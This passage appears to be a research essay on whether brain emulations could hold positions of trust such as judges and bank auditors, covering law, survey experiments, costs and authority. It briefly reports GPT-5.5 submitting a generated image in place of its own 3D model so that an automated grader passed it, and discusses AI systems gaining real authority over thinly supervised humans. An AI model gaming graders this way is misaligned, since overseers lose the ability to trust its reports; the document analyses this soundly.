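American eligibility rules would prevent a party from running the emulation of a president who had died after two terms, whether or not courts treated the two as the same person. A president must be a natural-born citizen aged at least 35, and nobody may be elected president more than twice. If courts treated the emulation as the same person, she would meet the age and citizenship requirements but would already have been elected twice. If they treated her as a new person, she would be too young, and she would not be a natural-born citizen because she was never born. An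 emulation of someone who had not yet been president would avoid this problem, provided that the courts treated the two as the same person.

Term limits also show what voters might reasonably fear from an emulated politician. Old age and death eventually remove even leaders whom nobody can vote out, but an emulation could stay in office indefinitely, and her supporters could keep a saved state of her in case anyone removed her.

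No country has given an AI system the legal powers of a minister, despite reports that Albania had. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, previously an assistant on the government's website for public services, as the minister who would make public contracts free of corruption. But Albania's constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to become ministers. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", so he holds the office and answers for it, even though Diella has the title.

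Diella has the face and voice of an Albanian actress, Anila Bisha, but was not copied from her mind. An emulated minister would have a particular person's mind and whatever face the government chose. Rama recommended Diella as a minister whom nobody could bribe or threaten. He could not say the same of a faithful copy of an Albanian politician, who would still have friends, cousins and old debts. Having a human mind may therefore count against a candidate where the public's main complaint is corruption.

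In surveys, voters have been less hostile to software in politics than one might expect. In 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, IE University in Spain found that 51% of Europeans favoured replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm, although 69% of the British respondents were opposed. Support has been scarcer in actual elections. In the 2024 British general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", promising to let an AI version of himself gather constituents' views and guide how he voted, and received 179 votes. One novelty candidate is weak evidence, but it is easier to favour replacing unnamed politicians than to vote for a particular machine.

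### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested how people react to AI judges and executives, but not to emulated ones. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran early experiments for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), in which participants read about a legal proceeding and rated its fairness. The proceedings varied in whether the judge was human or AI, whether the party got a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret. Participants rated human judges as fairer, but a hearing and an interpretable decision raised the AI judge's ratings, so that an AI judge with both could seem about as fair as a human judge with neither.

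People preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they doubted that an AI judge could understand a party's point of view. If that still holds, most of the public's objection to AI judges is about competence. An emulation would then inherit the preference for humans, but engineered AI could weaken that preference by improving.

*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Gizem Yalcin and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 1,822 participants. Participants trusted human judges more than algorithms and were more willing to take a case to one, even though they recognised that algorithms would be cheaper and faster. Trust also depended on whether the case was emotionally complicated, so an emulated judge might have a greater advantage over engineered AI in a custody dispute than in a dispute over an invoice.

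The closest thing to a test of an emulated executive is the "Wade Test", which Prithwiraj Choudhury, Bart Vanneste and Amirhossein Zohrehvand reported in 2024. They trained an AI on the past messages of Wade Foster, chief executive of the software company Zapier, and asked employees to judge whether answers came from Foster or the AI. The employees were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They rated answers as less helpful when they believed the AI had written them, whoever the real author was. In a second study, with a general audience and material from public companies, labelling an answer as AI-written lowered its rating.

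Foster's imitator was a simulation, since it learned from his writing and not from his brain. His own staff could barely tell that it wasn't him, so people may not be able to recognise a true copy when they meet one. If people mark down good answers when they learn that software produced them, they may also mark down an emulation's answers, unless "emulation of Wade Foster" sounds to them more like Foster than like software.

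Attitudes in companies have been shifting since then. Birchall cites a 2026 survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs by the software firm Board Intelligence. In it, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should keep. Board Intelligence sells AI to boards, so its respondents may be unusually interested in the subject. Some boards have given a bot a seat and a vote, though a recruiter of directors calls this very uncommon, and Board Intelligence's own chief executive thinks giving AI a formal vote would be a dangerous leap.

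Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied what people think such jobs require. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, they asked AI researchers and members of the American public which tasks on a list an AI could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience, meaning that it felt like something to be that AI. Someone who thinks that a good judge must be able to feel has a reason to reject an unfeeling machine, however accurate, and the same reason would support accepting an emulation if she was conscious.

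That advantage might not last. If people came to believe that engineered systems could feel, they could no longer exclude those systems for lacking feelings. The median researcher in the survey gave a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. Most respondents in both groups also thought that such AI should be accountable for its actions, so they didn't think only humans could be accountable.

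### How to test acceptance of an emulated official

None of these studies separates the effect of having a human mind from the effect of having a human body, because every AI in them lacks both. An experiment could separate them by asking people about four versions of the same arbitrator. Each version in the table differs from the one above it in only one respect.

| Who decides the case | Her name and manner | Her mind | A living body |
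|---|---|---|---|
| The arbitrator herself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her emulation | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI trained on her past decisions | Yes | No | No |
| An engineered AI with no persona | No | No | No |

Every participant would read the same ruling on the same dispute, such as one over a damaged shipment, and learn which of the four had decided it. They would rate the ruling's fairness and say whether they would accept it or appeal. If the emulation scored close to the living arbitrator, people would be responding to the mind. If the emulation scored close to the AI trained on the arbitrator's decisions, people would be treating the emulation as just another piece of software.

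Two further variations would help to identify people's reasons. Half of the participants would learn that all four make equally few mistakes, and the rest would learn nothing about mistakes. Separately, half would learn that the official can be sued and struck off, and the other half that the official cannot. The objection was about competence if learning of equal accuracy closed the gap between the living arbitrator and the others, and about accountability if learning that the official could be sued and struck off closed it. A gap that remained in both cases would point to a moral belief or a preference. To tell which, the researchers could ask whether people thought it wrong for others to use the same official or only disliked the idea for themselves.

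This design has sixteen groups. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 16/*d*² people per group. Detecting a small gap of 0.2 would take 400 people per group, or 6,400 in all. That would be enough to compare any two officials under the same conditions. Measuring how much a gap shrank when the conditions changed is harder, and the same sample could reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more.

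The participants could only imagine the emulation, and people who say they would accept one might still refuse to appear before it. Researchers could estimate the size of this problem using kinds of arbitrator that already exist. They could give pairs of new participants a real dispute over a modest sum, let them choose between a living human arbitrator and an engineered AI, and compare their choices with what similar people had said they would choose. The difference would suggest roughly how far to discount the original participants' answers about the emulation.

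## How much extra cost could greater trust justify?

The bank could afford a dearer auditor if she prevented large enough losses. Let p(AI) be the probability that the engineered auditor seriously fails the bank in a given year, for example by hiding a fraud, and let p(em) be the same probability for the emulation. The bank should hire the emulation if

(p(AI) − p(em)) × L > C

where L is the loss that such a failure would cause and C is the extra yearly cost of the emulation.

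The emulation's probability of failure has to include the chance that the copying went wrong. C has to include the price of running the emulation and the money lost to any smaller errors that a more accurate engineered auditor would have caught. L depends on who is deciding. If a collapse would cost the bank's shareholders $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, the shareholders would use $1 billion for L and a regulator would use $10 billion.

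The rule assumes risk neutrality, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $100 million. Many banks would pay more than $100 million to avoid that risk, because they might not survive the loss. If a bank has $12 billion of capital and considers each halving of it equally bad, losing $10 billion is about 2.15 times as bad as the rule assumes. That bank would pay the same price for a little under half the reduction in risk. Shareholders may want to pay less than the rule implies, since they can't lose more than they invested.

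### What an emulation would cost to run

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (LessWrong user djbinder, 2026) estimates that one emulation would occupy the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and could run at up to about five times human speed. At the central figure of 20,000 chips, each rented for $2 an hour, the emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour.

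The calculation starts from a model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe as moderately complex, which divides each neuron into five electrical compartments. The brain's 86 billion neurons signal to each other through about 170 trillion junctions, called synapses. Recalculating every synapse 10,000 times a second takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which would need about 200,000 H100s. Moving the data in and out of memory would raise the number of H100s to between 400,000 and a million.

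Most of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so no signal has arrived in more than 99.9% of the updates. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives would run 10 to 50 times faster overall, and storing numbers less precisely would double the speed again. But djbinder also counts the computation for the lasting changes in synapses that learning requires, which Zanichelli and colleagues leave out.

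Memory capacity then sets the number of chips. The state of all the synapses takes up about 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that state takes about 40,000 chips. The central figure of 20,000 assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still behave correctly without them.

These numbers are rough, and Anthropic's language model Claude wrote most of the appendix that derives them. The rent they use is also out of date. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price in mid-October that was higher still, at $3.53. At $2.74, the central estimate becomes about $55,000 an hour.

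The scan costs extra. djbinder estimates that scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 fast microscopes, which would cost roughly $4 billion at today's prices. Spread over ten years of service by one auditor, that would add $400 million a year. With a hundred copies of the auditor, the added cost would fall to $4 million a year each, but the copies would need two million chips, about 5% of the AI computing power projected for the end of 2026 in a forecast cited in the memo.

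### A worked example

The table applies the rule to an auditor who works 2,000 hours a year. The calculation is not from the memo and leaves out the cost of the scan, and the losses are invented for illustration. The first two rows treat the engineered auditor as free, which makes little difference because a current AI model can write a 2,000-word report for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours.

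| Cost of the emulation | Extra cost per year | Reduction in yearly risk needed if $1 billion is at stake | Reduction needed if $10 billion is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 an hour, at human speed | $80 million | 8 percentage points | 0.8 points |
| $40,000 an hour, at five times human speed | $16 million | 1.6 points | 0.16 points |
| $100 an hour more than engineered AI | $200,000 | 0.02 points | 0.002 points |

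At five times human speed, the auditor finishes 2,000 hours of work in 400 hours, so the bank rents the chips for a fifth of the time. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that doubling an emulation's speed doubles the computing it needs but not the memory. Running her faster therefore saves money, because the bank needs 20,000 chips to hold her memory at either speed, and at human speed much of their processing power would sit idle.

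Each threshold is also a minimum failure rate for the engineered auditor, because even a perfect emulation can't remove more risk than there is. With $1 billion at stake and an emulation running at human speed, the extra cost is justified only if the engineered auditor has at least an 8% chance of a serious failure each year. A bank that believed the risk was that high would not use the engineered auditor at all. With $10 billion at stake, the minimum is 0.8%, or one serious failure in 125 years, which is easier to believe of a new and poorly understood system. It is uncertain whether an emulation would fail less often, given the doubts about her motives and mistakes. A 1% yearly chance of failure from faulty copying would more than cancel a gain of 0.8 percentage points.

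The bank could reduce the cost by running her only for the most important decisions. Forty hours a year at human speed would cost $1.6 million, and storing two petabytes the rest of the time would add about $480,000 at the ordinary cloud price that djbinder uses. With $10 billion at stake, she would need to cut the yearly risk by only about 0.02 percentage points to justify that cost. This works if the bank knows in advance which decisions are dangerous, but a fraud hidden in routine accounts might never reach her.

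### Why the estimates differ so much

The first and last rows of the table differ by a factor of 400. The high figure comes from simulating every important synapse on today's chips. The low figure is closer to the world of *The Age of Em*, in which Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap and works out what would follow. He expects competition to push almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an emulation's hardware, but he does not estimate that cost from a count of synapses. The high figure is therefore for an early emulation, while Hanson describes an economy in which the technology has already become cheap, so the two are not rival forecasts.

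Better hardware may not close the gap quickly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the processing power of leading supercomputers grew about 42,400-fold between 2004 and 2024, while their memory, which is what limits the emulation, grew only about 540-fold. These figures are for whole machines, so they don't show how much memory per dollar improved. Rental prices can also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

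A simpler model of the brain would save much more. *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (Andregg, 2023) suggests that emulation may be easier than people assume if simulating the brain's circuits is enough. Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for a 2020 report on the computing power needed to match the brain, and his central estimate was about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Some fifteen H100s could supply that for about $30 an hour, even without using their specialized AI circuits. But Carlsmith was estimating the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks as well as a brain does, which an engineered auditor could do without resembling any particular person.

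Engineers might also train a small neural network to imitate a full emulation, a technique called distillation. In djbinder's view, this would probably work for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour. Imitating how her beliefs and loyalties change over months might require running the full emulation through months or years of experience to produce the training data, which would be expensive and, if she is conscious, morally troubling. These slow changes include dangerous ones, such as an auditor growing too fond of a client. The distilled copy would also be a simulation, not an emulation, so the bank would save money but lose its main reason for trusting her.

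The cost could also be far higher than $40,000 an hour. Estimates of the computing power needed for a human emulation run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, and Zanichelli and colleagues call the requirement "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. djbinder's figure after all the savings is 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, near the bottom of that range. If character depended on the behaviour of individual molecules, no existing computer could run the auditor at a useful speed.

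### The living auditor

The bank can also hire a living auditor and give her AI tools. djbinder estimates that a senior professional costs about $200 an hour, or $400,000 for 2,000 hours, compared with $8,000 to $40,000 for each hour of an emulation's work. With $10 billion at stake, the living auditor is worth her pay if she cuts the yearly risk of losing it by at least 0.004 percentage points. Nobody disputes that she is a natural person, so she can sign the accounts, be sued and go to prison.

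If the woman who was copied could do the job herself, the emulation has to be better than her as well as better than the engineered AI. That is hard, because a faithful copy of an honest woman is at best about as honest as she is. Any further reduction in risk would have to come from what only software can do, such as passing thousands of staged tests or forgetting a client's secrets. The $16 million needed to run the emulation at full speed for a year's work would also pay forty living auditors, who would be less likely than forty copies to share a weakness.

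djbinder therefore doubts that emulations would add much legitimacy to AI oversight, because humans with AI tools can already provide that legitimacy for far less money. The argument is strong at present prices but depends on them. If an emulation cost only $100 an hour more than a nearly free engineered system, she would be cheaper than the living auditor, and the bank would have to decide whether her lower price made up for her uncertain legal status.

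### Could only a fast mind supervise fast machines?

Supporters of emulation can reply that a living auditor is too slow. If engineered systems make decisions in milliseconds, a person who reads their reports the next morning may have the right to decide but no real control over what happens. An emulation would offer human judgement faster.

In his blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson argues that a faster mind can out-think opponents in a negotiation, and that one fast manager can coordinate tasks that would otherwise need several managers and many meetings. He suggests that a single very fast emulation might fill the top thousand or more management jobs in a large organisation. She could also become rich enough to own much of the firm, which would reduce conflicts between owners and managers. The firm would then need to trust only one mind, but it would have little protection if she proved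 untrustworthy.

These predictions depend on speed-ups of much more than fivefold. One of Hanson's examples, as a commenter describes it in *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, is a company whose 64 teams all report to one boss running at about 21 times human speed. *Fast Em Bosses* assumes that an emulation's cost rises in proportion to its speed up to perhaps a million times human speed. In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson bases his estimate of top speed partly on how fast signals travel. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, more than a million times faster than the fastest nerve fibres.

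The fivefold limit arises instead because the simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all 20,000 chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step has to fit into 20 microseconds. The neurons alone take about 11, which leaves about 9 for handling synapses and passing signals between chips. At ten times human speed, each step would have to fit into 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neurons. Adding chips would shorten the calculation but raise the cost, and at a hundred times human speed a single message across the network would use up the whole step. Hanson's higher speeds would therefore need hardware designed for simulating brains. The largest such machine that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Intel's Hala Point, has 128 billion synapses, so matching a human brain would take more than 1,300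 of these machines.

A fivefold speed-up would not let the auditor check every decision an engineered system made. If each loan took her a minute of thought and she worked without a break, she could review 7,200 a day, less than 1% of the output of a system that made a million decisions a day. Like a living auditor, she would have to examine a sample and rely on other software to flag suspicious cases. Five living auditors together could review cases as fast as she could.

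Her speed would help most in a crisis with a deadline and work that is hard to divide. If the bank discovered on a Friday night that its trading system might have hidden a $10 billion loss, she could fit ten days of continuous thought into the 48 hours before Monday. The chips would cost about $1.9 million, so she would be worth using if she improved the chance of averting the loss by 0.02 percentage points more than a living team could. But the bank might not find 20,000 chips at short notice. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that suppliers had no on-demand capacity left for any type of chip. Reserving enough chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $350 million. A regulator could keep one emulation ready for a hundred banks at $3.5 million each, provided that no two banks had a crisis on the same weekend.

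## Would the trust advantage fade as engineered AI improved?

As engineered AI improved, an emulated auditor who was worth her cost one year would face a stronger AI rival the next. Hanson gives the strongest reasons to think she could keep her job. In his Overcoming Bias post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he notes that some new technologies largely replace old ones and others don't. Asphalt carries far more traffic than gravel, and air conditioning has largely replaced thick walls and fans in rich, hot countries. But people still walk despite cars and trains, and still build with wood despite steel.

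According to Hanson, an old technology lasts if the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies from one use to another. He gives no formula, but a simple one illustrates the point. If the advantage follows a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the old technology remains better in this share of uses:

share = Φ(−*m*/*s*)

Here Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. If the new technology's average advantage is one standard deviation, the old technology keeps about 16% of uses. At two standard deviations it keeps 2.3%, and at three it keeps 0.1%.

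Mental work varies widely, so Hanson expects human minds to keep a good part of it for a long time once they run on the same hardware as other software. He also expects emulations to win back jobs that living people had recently lost to computers, because he assumes emulations will soon cost much less than people. He is writing about productivity, but his argument applies well to positions of trust, because engineered AI's advantage is probably smallest there.

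However, the advantage also depends on price. In a discussion among readers of the newsletter Understanding AI, one notes that people pay an accountant $500 to $1,500 for a tax return that software would prepare for $50 to $100. Another replies that far more people choose the cheaper option. A niche can evidently survive at ten times the price, but if an emulation costs $40,000 an hour, its report would cost over a million times as much as an engineered system's.

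Hanson's second argument, in *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, is that if emulations arrive before other software has displaced most workers, designers will rely on them, and systems for work, trade and politics will stay matched to human minds for longer. He compares this to the position of a Microsoft engineer in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016. The engineer should hope that Microsoft stays dominant, because later programmers will then build on its designs instead of starting again. If so, banks that employed emulated auditors would keep the interviews and written explanations that suit such minds, and an engineered auditor would have to fit in with them.

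Hanson measures "longer" in doublings of the world economy, which could mean only a few years if growth were very fast. A reader of the post asks what lasting influence horses had on transport. If they had very little, emulations might also leave few traces once something better replaced them.

### Has one breakthrough produced general AI?

Hanson's confidence depends on his assumption that no single team will invent general AI. He considers it "pretty crazy" to expect that one or a few insights will let a team quickly build a system far better than all others at almost all mental work. He expects the economy to slowly accumulate many specific tools, leaving plenty of tasks for emulations whenever they appear.

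Progress has depended more on a few big ideas than this suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates that the computing needed for language models to reach the same performance fell 3,360-fold between 2017 and 2023. It attributes a factor of 352 to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a factor of 3.7 to a better rule for balancing model size against training data. Together these make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. However, the estimate extrapolates from very small models, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributes only a sevenfold gain to the transformer, or about 20% of nine years' progress.

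Even on the higher estimate, the transformer did not give one team a sudden lead. Gundlach and colleagues find that its advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computing used, so the benefits arrived over years as companies bought more chips. The idea also spread, and several companies now sell models of broadly similar ability. Hanson's assumption has therefore held so far.

The conclusion he draws from it has held up less well, because the resulting systems are general anyway. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single number predicts a model's scores on 39 different tests fairly well. Whether one underlying ability drives all the scores or developers are paying to improve each skill separately, each new model tends to be better at most things at once. In the formula, *m* is rising for most tasks, so wide variation between tasks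 protects human minds only for a while.

AI performance still varies considerably from task to task. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best result rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year, and stronger models have come out since. Success did not depend on how long a project takes a person. The models finished some coding and digital art projects in minutes but could not transcribe music. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, caution that such projects are too self-contained to show that AI could take over whole professions.

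Auditing a bank is much less self-contained, so the emulation's advantage might outlast these tests. But it would be rash to assume that engineered AI will improve through the slow accumulation of separate tools that Hanson had in mind. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development work led by its model Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

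### Trust from a long record

People could come to trust engineered auditors the way they come to trust anyone, by seeing them do the job well for years. Suppose the woman whose brain the bank scanned completed ten audits a year for thirty years, and nobody found a serious fault. By the 3/*n* rule for clean records, her 300 audits show only that her failure rate is probably below 1%. If an engineered auditor completes 3,000 audits in a year and independent checkers find no serious fault, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. Even if its maker replaces it every six months and nobody gives the new version credit for the old one's work, 1,500 clean audits are enough to show that a version's failure rate is probably below 0.2%.

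But an audit record is only reliable if someone checks the audits, and checking thousands of them is expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried to save money by building an automated judge to grade AI models' work on its freelance projects. After the researchers tuned the judge on older models, it matched human evaluators on those models. On two newer models it was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when humans accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when humans accepted 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator instead of from its own crude 3D model. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see this, but the judge couldn't reliably operate the software. If AI systems checked the audits, the record might look best for the newest auditor, which people know least about.

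The public may also place its trust in the company that makes the auditor. One reader at Understanding AI suggests that AI companies might eventually have so much reputation at stake that people would trust an AI chief executive more than a human one. Another asks what it would take for someone in a police cell to believe that a chatbot lawyer wasn't passing everything to the police. A third thinks humans keep an advantage because nobody can read or alter the contents of a brain. An emulation lacks that advantage because whoever runs her computer could do both, so a prisoner who shouldn't trust the chatbot shouldn't trust an emulated lawyer on a police server either.

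Better inspection could make reputation matter less for everyone. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, observes that lenders already rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches, and suggests that future auditors might verify a mind's qualities by examining it directly. If auditors could do this for an engineered system, the emulation's thirty years of good conduct would be like the watch, a hard-earned sign of something the bank could check for itself.

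### Who makes the decision?

The emulation could also keep her job and lose her influence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their model, a subordinate investigates several possible projects and recommends one, and a superior can overrule the recommendation. The superior learns enough to judge for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, her best course is to approve whatever he recommends, provided that their interests are close enough, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority over a share of decisions equal to

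(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose the emulation is head of lending and an engineered system recommends 10,000 loans a day. The system has good information about 99% of them, and she has time to study 100, so *E* is 0.01. The system effectively decides 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%, of the loans. If she runs at five times human speed, she can study 500, and the share it decides falls only to 94%. She would still have good reason to defer to it. If the loans it recommends are worth 90% as much to the bank as the ones she would have chosen, approving them all unread earns most of the available profit, while refusing every loan she hadn't studied would give up nearly all of it.

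Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and an official who supervises fast machines would face both. They also find that a superior may gain by handing over formal authority, because a subordinate who can't be overruled works harder to find good projects. An engineered system would probably investigate just as thoroughly without formal authority. The bank therefore has little reason to take that authority away from the emulation, and she might keep it for decades after losing most of her real authority. A reader at Understanding AI compares this kind of human accountability to the lift operators who stayed on for a while after lifts became automatic.

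An official who reads everything can still lose control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options managers see and how to describe the trade-offs between them. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts an office where a manager decides whether to adopt the system's recommendations with one where they take effect unless an employee justifies an exception. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is meaningful only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation.

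AI companies already provide an example. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them. They estimate that people review about 0.0001% or less of all agent activity. Senior staff still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model, but other AI systems filter and summarise the evidence before it reaches them. Developers have also acknowledged that their teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

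These companies are under strong pressure to remove the remaining people. Anthropic has said that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. If an emulation five times as fast as a person gave that input instead, a job that now takes 100 minutes would take 36, with 20 minutes of machine work and 16 of waiting. A competitor that used no human mind at all would finish in 20 minutes, nearly twice as fast.

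*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such pressures could lead people to lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power, as institutions replace human work and judgement with cheaper and better substitutes. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind. Politicians would still vote on laws, but AI would advise them on which laws to pass, draft the text and tell them what existing law means.

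Emulated officials might slow this process. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because they depend on people, such as soldiers who can refuse an order. An emulation could refuse too, but a government that can test thousands of copies could select one that never does. In the same paper, they note that governments may like AI officials because such officials don't take bribes, build up their own followings or resist on principle. A faithful emulation might do all three, so rulers could prefer engineered AI in the same posts where citizens would want a human mind.

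However, an employer may have reason to keep some decisions away from a more accurate AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes research showing that an employer may do this to preserve a worker's effort, because people who expect the machine to decide have less reason to develop their own judgement. A bank might likewise reserve some real decisions for the emulation to keep her alert.

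Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society sliding towards catastrophe almost unopposed. He expects people to organise against AI, grow attached to existing ways of doing things and resist when they feel pushed. He also notes that a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. A bank might therefore keep an emulated auditor with real power because its depositors would panic without her, however good an engineered AI auditor was. The same process would work against emulations if depositors came to fear them instead.

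### Editing the emulation

An emulation who wants to keep real authority could try to become more like her rivals. Bostrom imagines uploaded minds that rent an arithmetic module when they have accounts to do, then a language module, and finally an "executive-module" that examines their goals and manages their affairs. Those who insist on doing everything themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. If the auditor did this, a machine inside her own mind would end up making her decisions, and the bank would be relying on little more than her name.

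Bostrom does not claim that this will happen. He suspects that human-type minds may be the best design only for human brain tissue, but he allows that mental abilities may work well only when they have developed together. In that case, something close to a whole human mind would remain the best combination, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that no part can change without affecting others. Such tangling would make profitable edits harder to find, but it would also make their side effects harder to predict. It would also make her warning that edited brains could quickly become inhuman more plausible.

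One likely edit is removing the capacity to take offence, which a reader of Hanson's post predicted for help-line workers. Suppose a firm makes this edit to a copy of an experienced negotiator because opponents have learned to provoke her into ending talks early. In the short term, she stays calm and finishes more deals.

But her temper was also useful. Suppose two firms must agree on how to divide a $100 million gain from a merger, and neither gets anything if talks fail. The old negotiator would have been angry enough to walk out at any offer below $30 million, and opponents who knew this offered at least that much. The edited one prefers $1 million to nothing, and an opponent who hears about the edit may offer only $1 million. Her firm can order her to reject anything under $30 million, but the order helps only if the other side believes she will obey it when obeying costs her employer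 money.

Other effects are harder to foresee. She may have relied on the sting of an insult to tell a bluff from real contempt. The concern for her standing that made her touchy may also have made her ashamed to lie. Without resentment, she might go on trusting someone who had cheated her, and that would show only after months of dealings. These effects are uncertain because nobody knows which circuits the reactions share. The firm could compare edited and unedited copies in the same negotiations, but it would find only the differences it thought to look for. Even ten edits would make 45 pairs that might interact, and Bostrom warns that changes to emotional or mental capacities could combine in ways nobody can fully predict.

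Competition will push harder for editing in some jobs than in others. A help line's customers care about the answer, so its owner gains by trimming whatever parts of an emulation don't help produce one. But a bank that edited its emulated auditor would destroy the familiar character it pays extra for. Unedited emulations could therefore have a lasting market in positions of trust. That market would need inspectors who could detect secret changes, because otherwise an owner could make an emulation slightly cheaper to run or more obliging to clients and still charge the full price.

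### If engineered AI comes first

In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson also considers a future less favourable to emulations, in which ordinary software displaces most workers before anyone can emulate a brain. By the time engineers understand brains well, they may have invested so much in other designs that borrowing from brains is no longer worthwhile. Hanson is writing about software design, but it is plausible to infer that the same would happen to trust.

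According to Pistillo and colleagues, developers expect AI to be building its own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028, while Schons guesses that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s. By then, a banker who started work in 2026 would have used engineered AI for her whole career. Insurers would have about twenty years of claims data on engineered auditors and none on emulated ones. Regulators would have rules for testing engineered auditors, and clients would keep their records in formats that suited those auditors. Most people would still find an emulation more familiar as a person, but they would be less used to having one as an auditor.

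There might also be fewer people worth copying. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will soon take it over. An auditor who started in 2018 could have thirty years of experience by 2048. But if banks stopped training human auditors in 2035, the youngest, then 25, would reach 65 in 2075. Once they had all died, new emulations would have to come from old scans or from people who had never done the job.

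Two decades with engineered AI could instead leave people disillusioned with it. If engineered auditors had missed or concealed several large frauds, a bank might welcome an emulation because she was different. If a rule or habit had kept some senior posts for humans, she could start in one of those. Even if emulations came first, their lead might be short. Salamon points out that if human researchers can design general AI, emulated ones can do it faster, so emulations would soon build their own competitors unless someone stopped the research.

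### Signs of trust moving

People might use engineered AI more without trusting it more. As *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* notes, employees may have to follow a system they distrust, or may value its advice without accepting its right to direct them. The best evidence would come from people who are free to choose between engineered AI and emulations and who have something to lose. Until emulations exist, studies could use living professionals in their place.

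| What to measure | Trust moving towards engineered AI | Trust moving towards human minds |
|---|---|---|
| Price of insurance against a bad audit | Falls when an engineered system does the audit | Falls when a person or emulation does it |
| Choice of arbitrator at equal fees | More parties choose the engineered system | More parties choose the person or emulation |
| Customers' behaviour after an engineered auditor fails badly | They soon return to banks that use one | They stay with banks that don't |
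| Extra price for an unedited emulation | Shrinks | Grows |

The insurance price is probably the best of these, because an insurer that trusts the wrong auditor loses money. But a policy might cost less for a human auditor only because courts know how to assign blame to a human.

Measuring how much authority an emulation really has requires a separate test. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. Official records would often list the emulation as the decision-maker even if she only approved an AI's recommendation, so a regulator could also plant errors among the recommendations she receives. If she caught 60 out of 100 in her first year at a bank and 15 out of 100 in her fifth, the AI would have taken over most of her job, even if the bank's customers still believed she was in charge.

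## Could laws that favour emulations survive competition?

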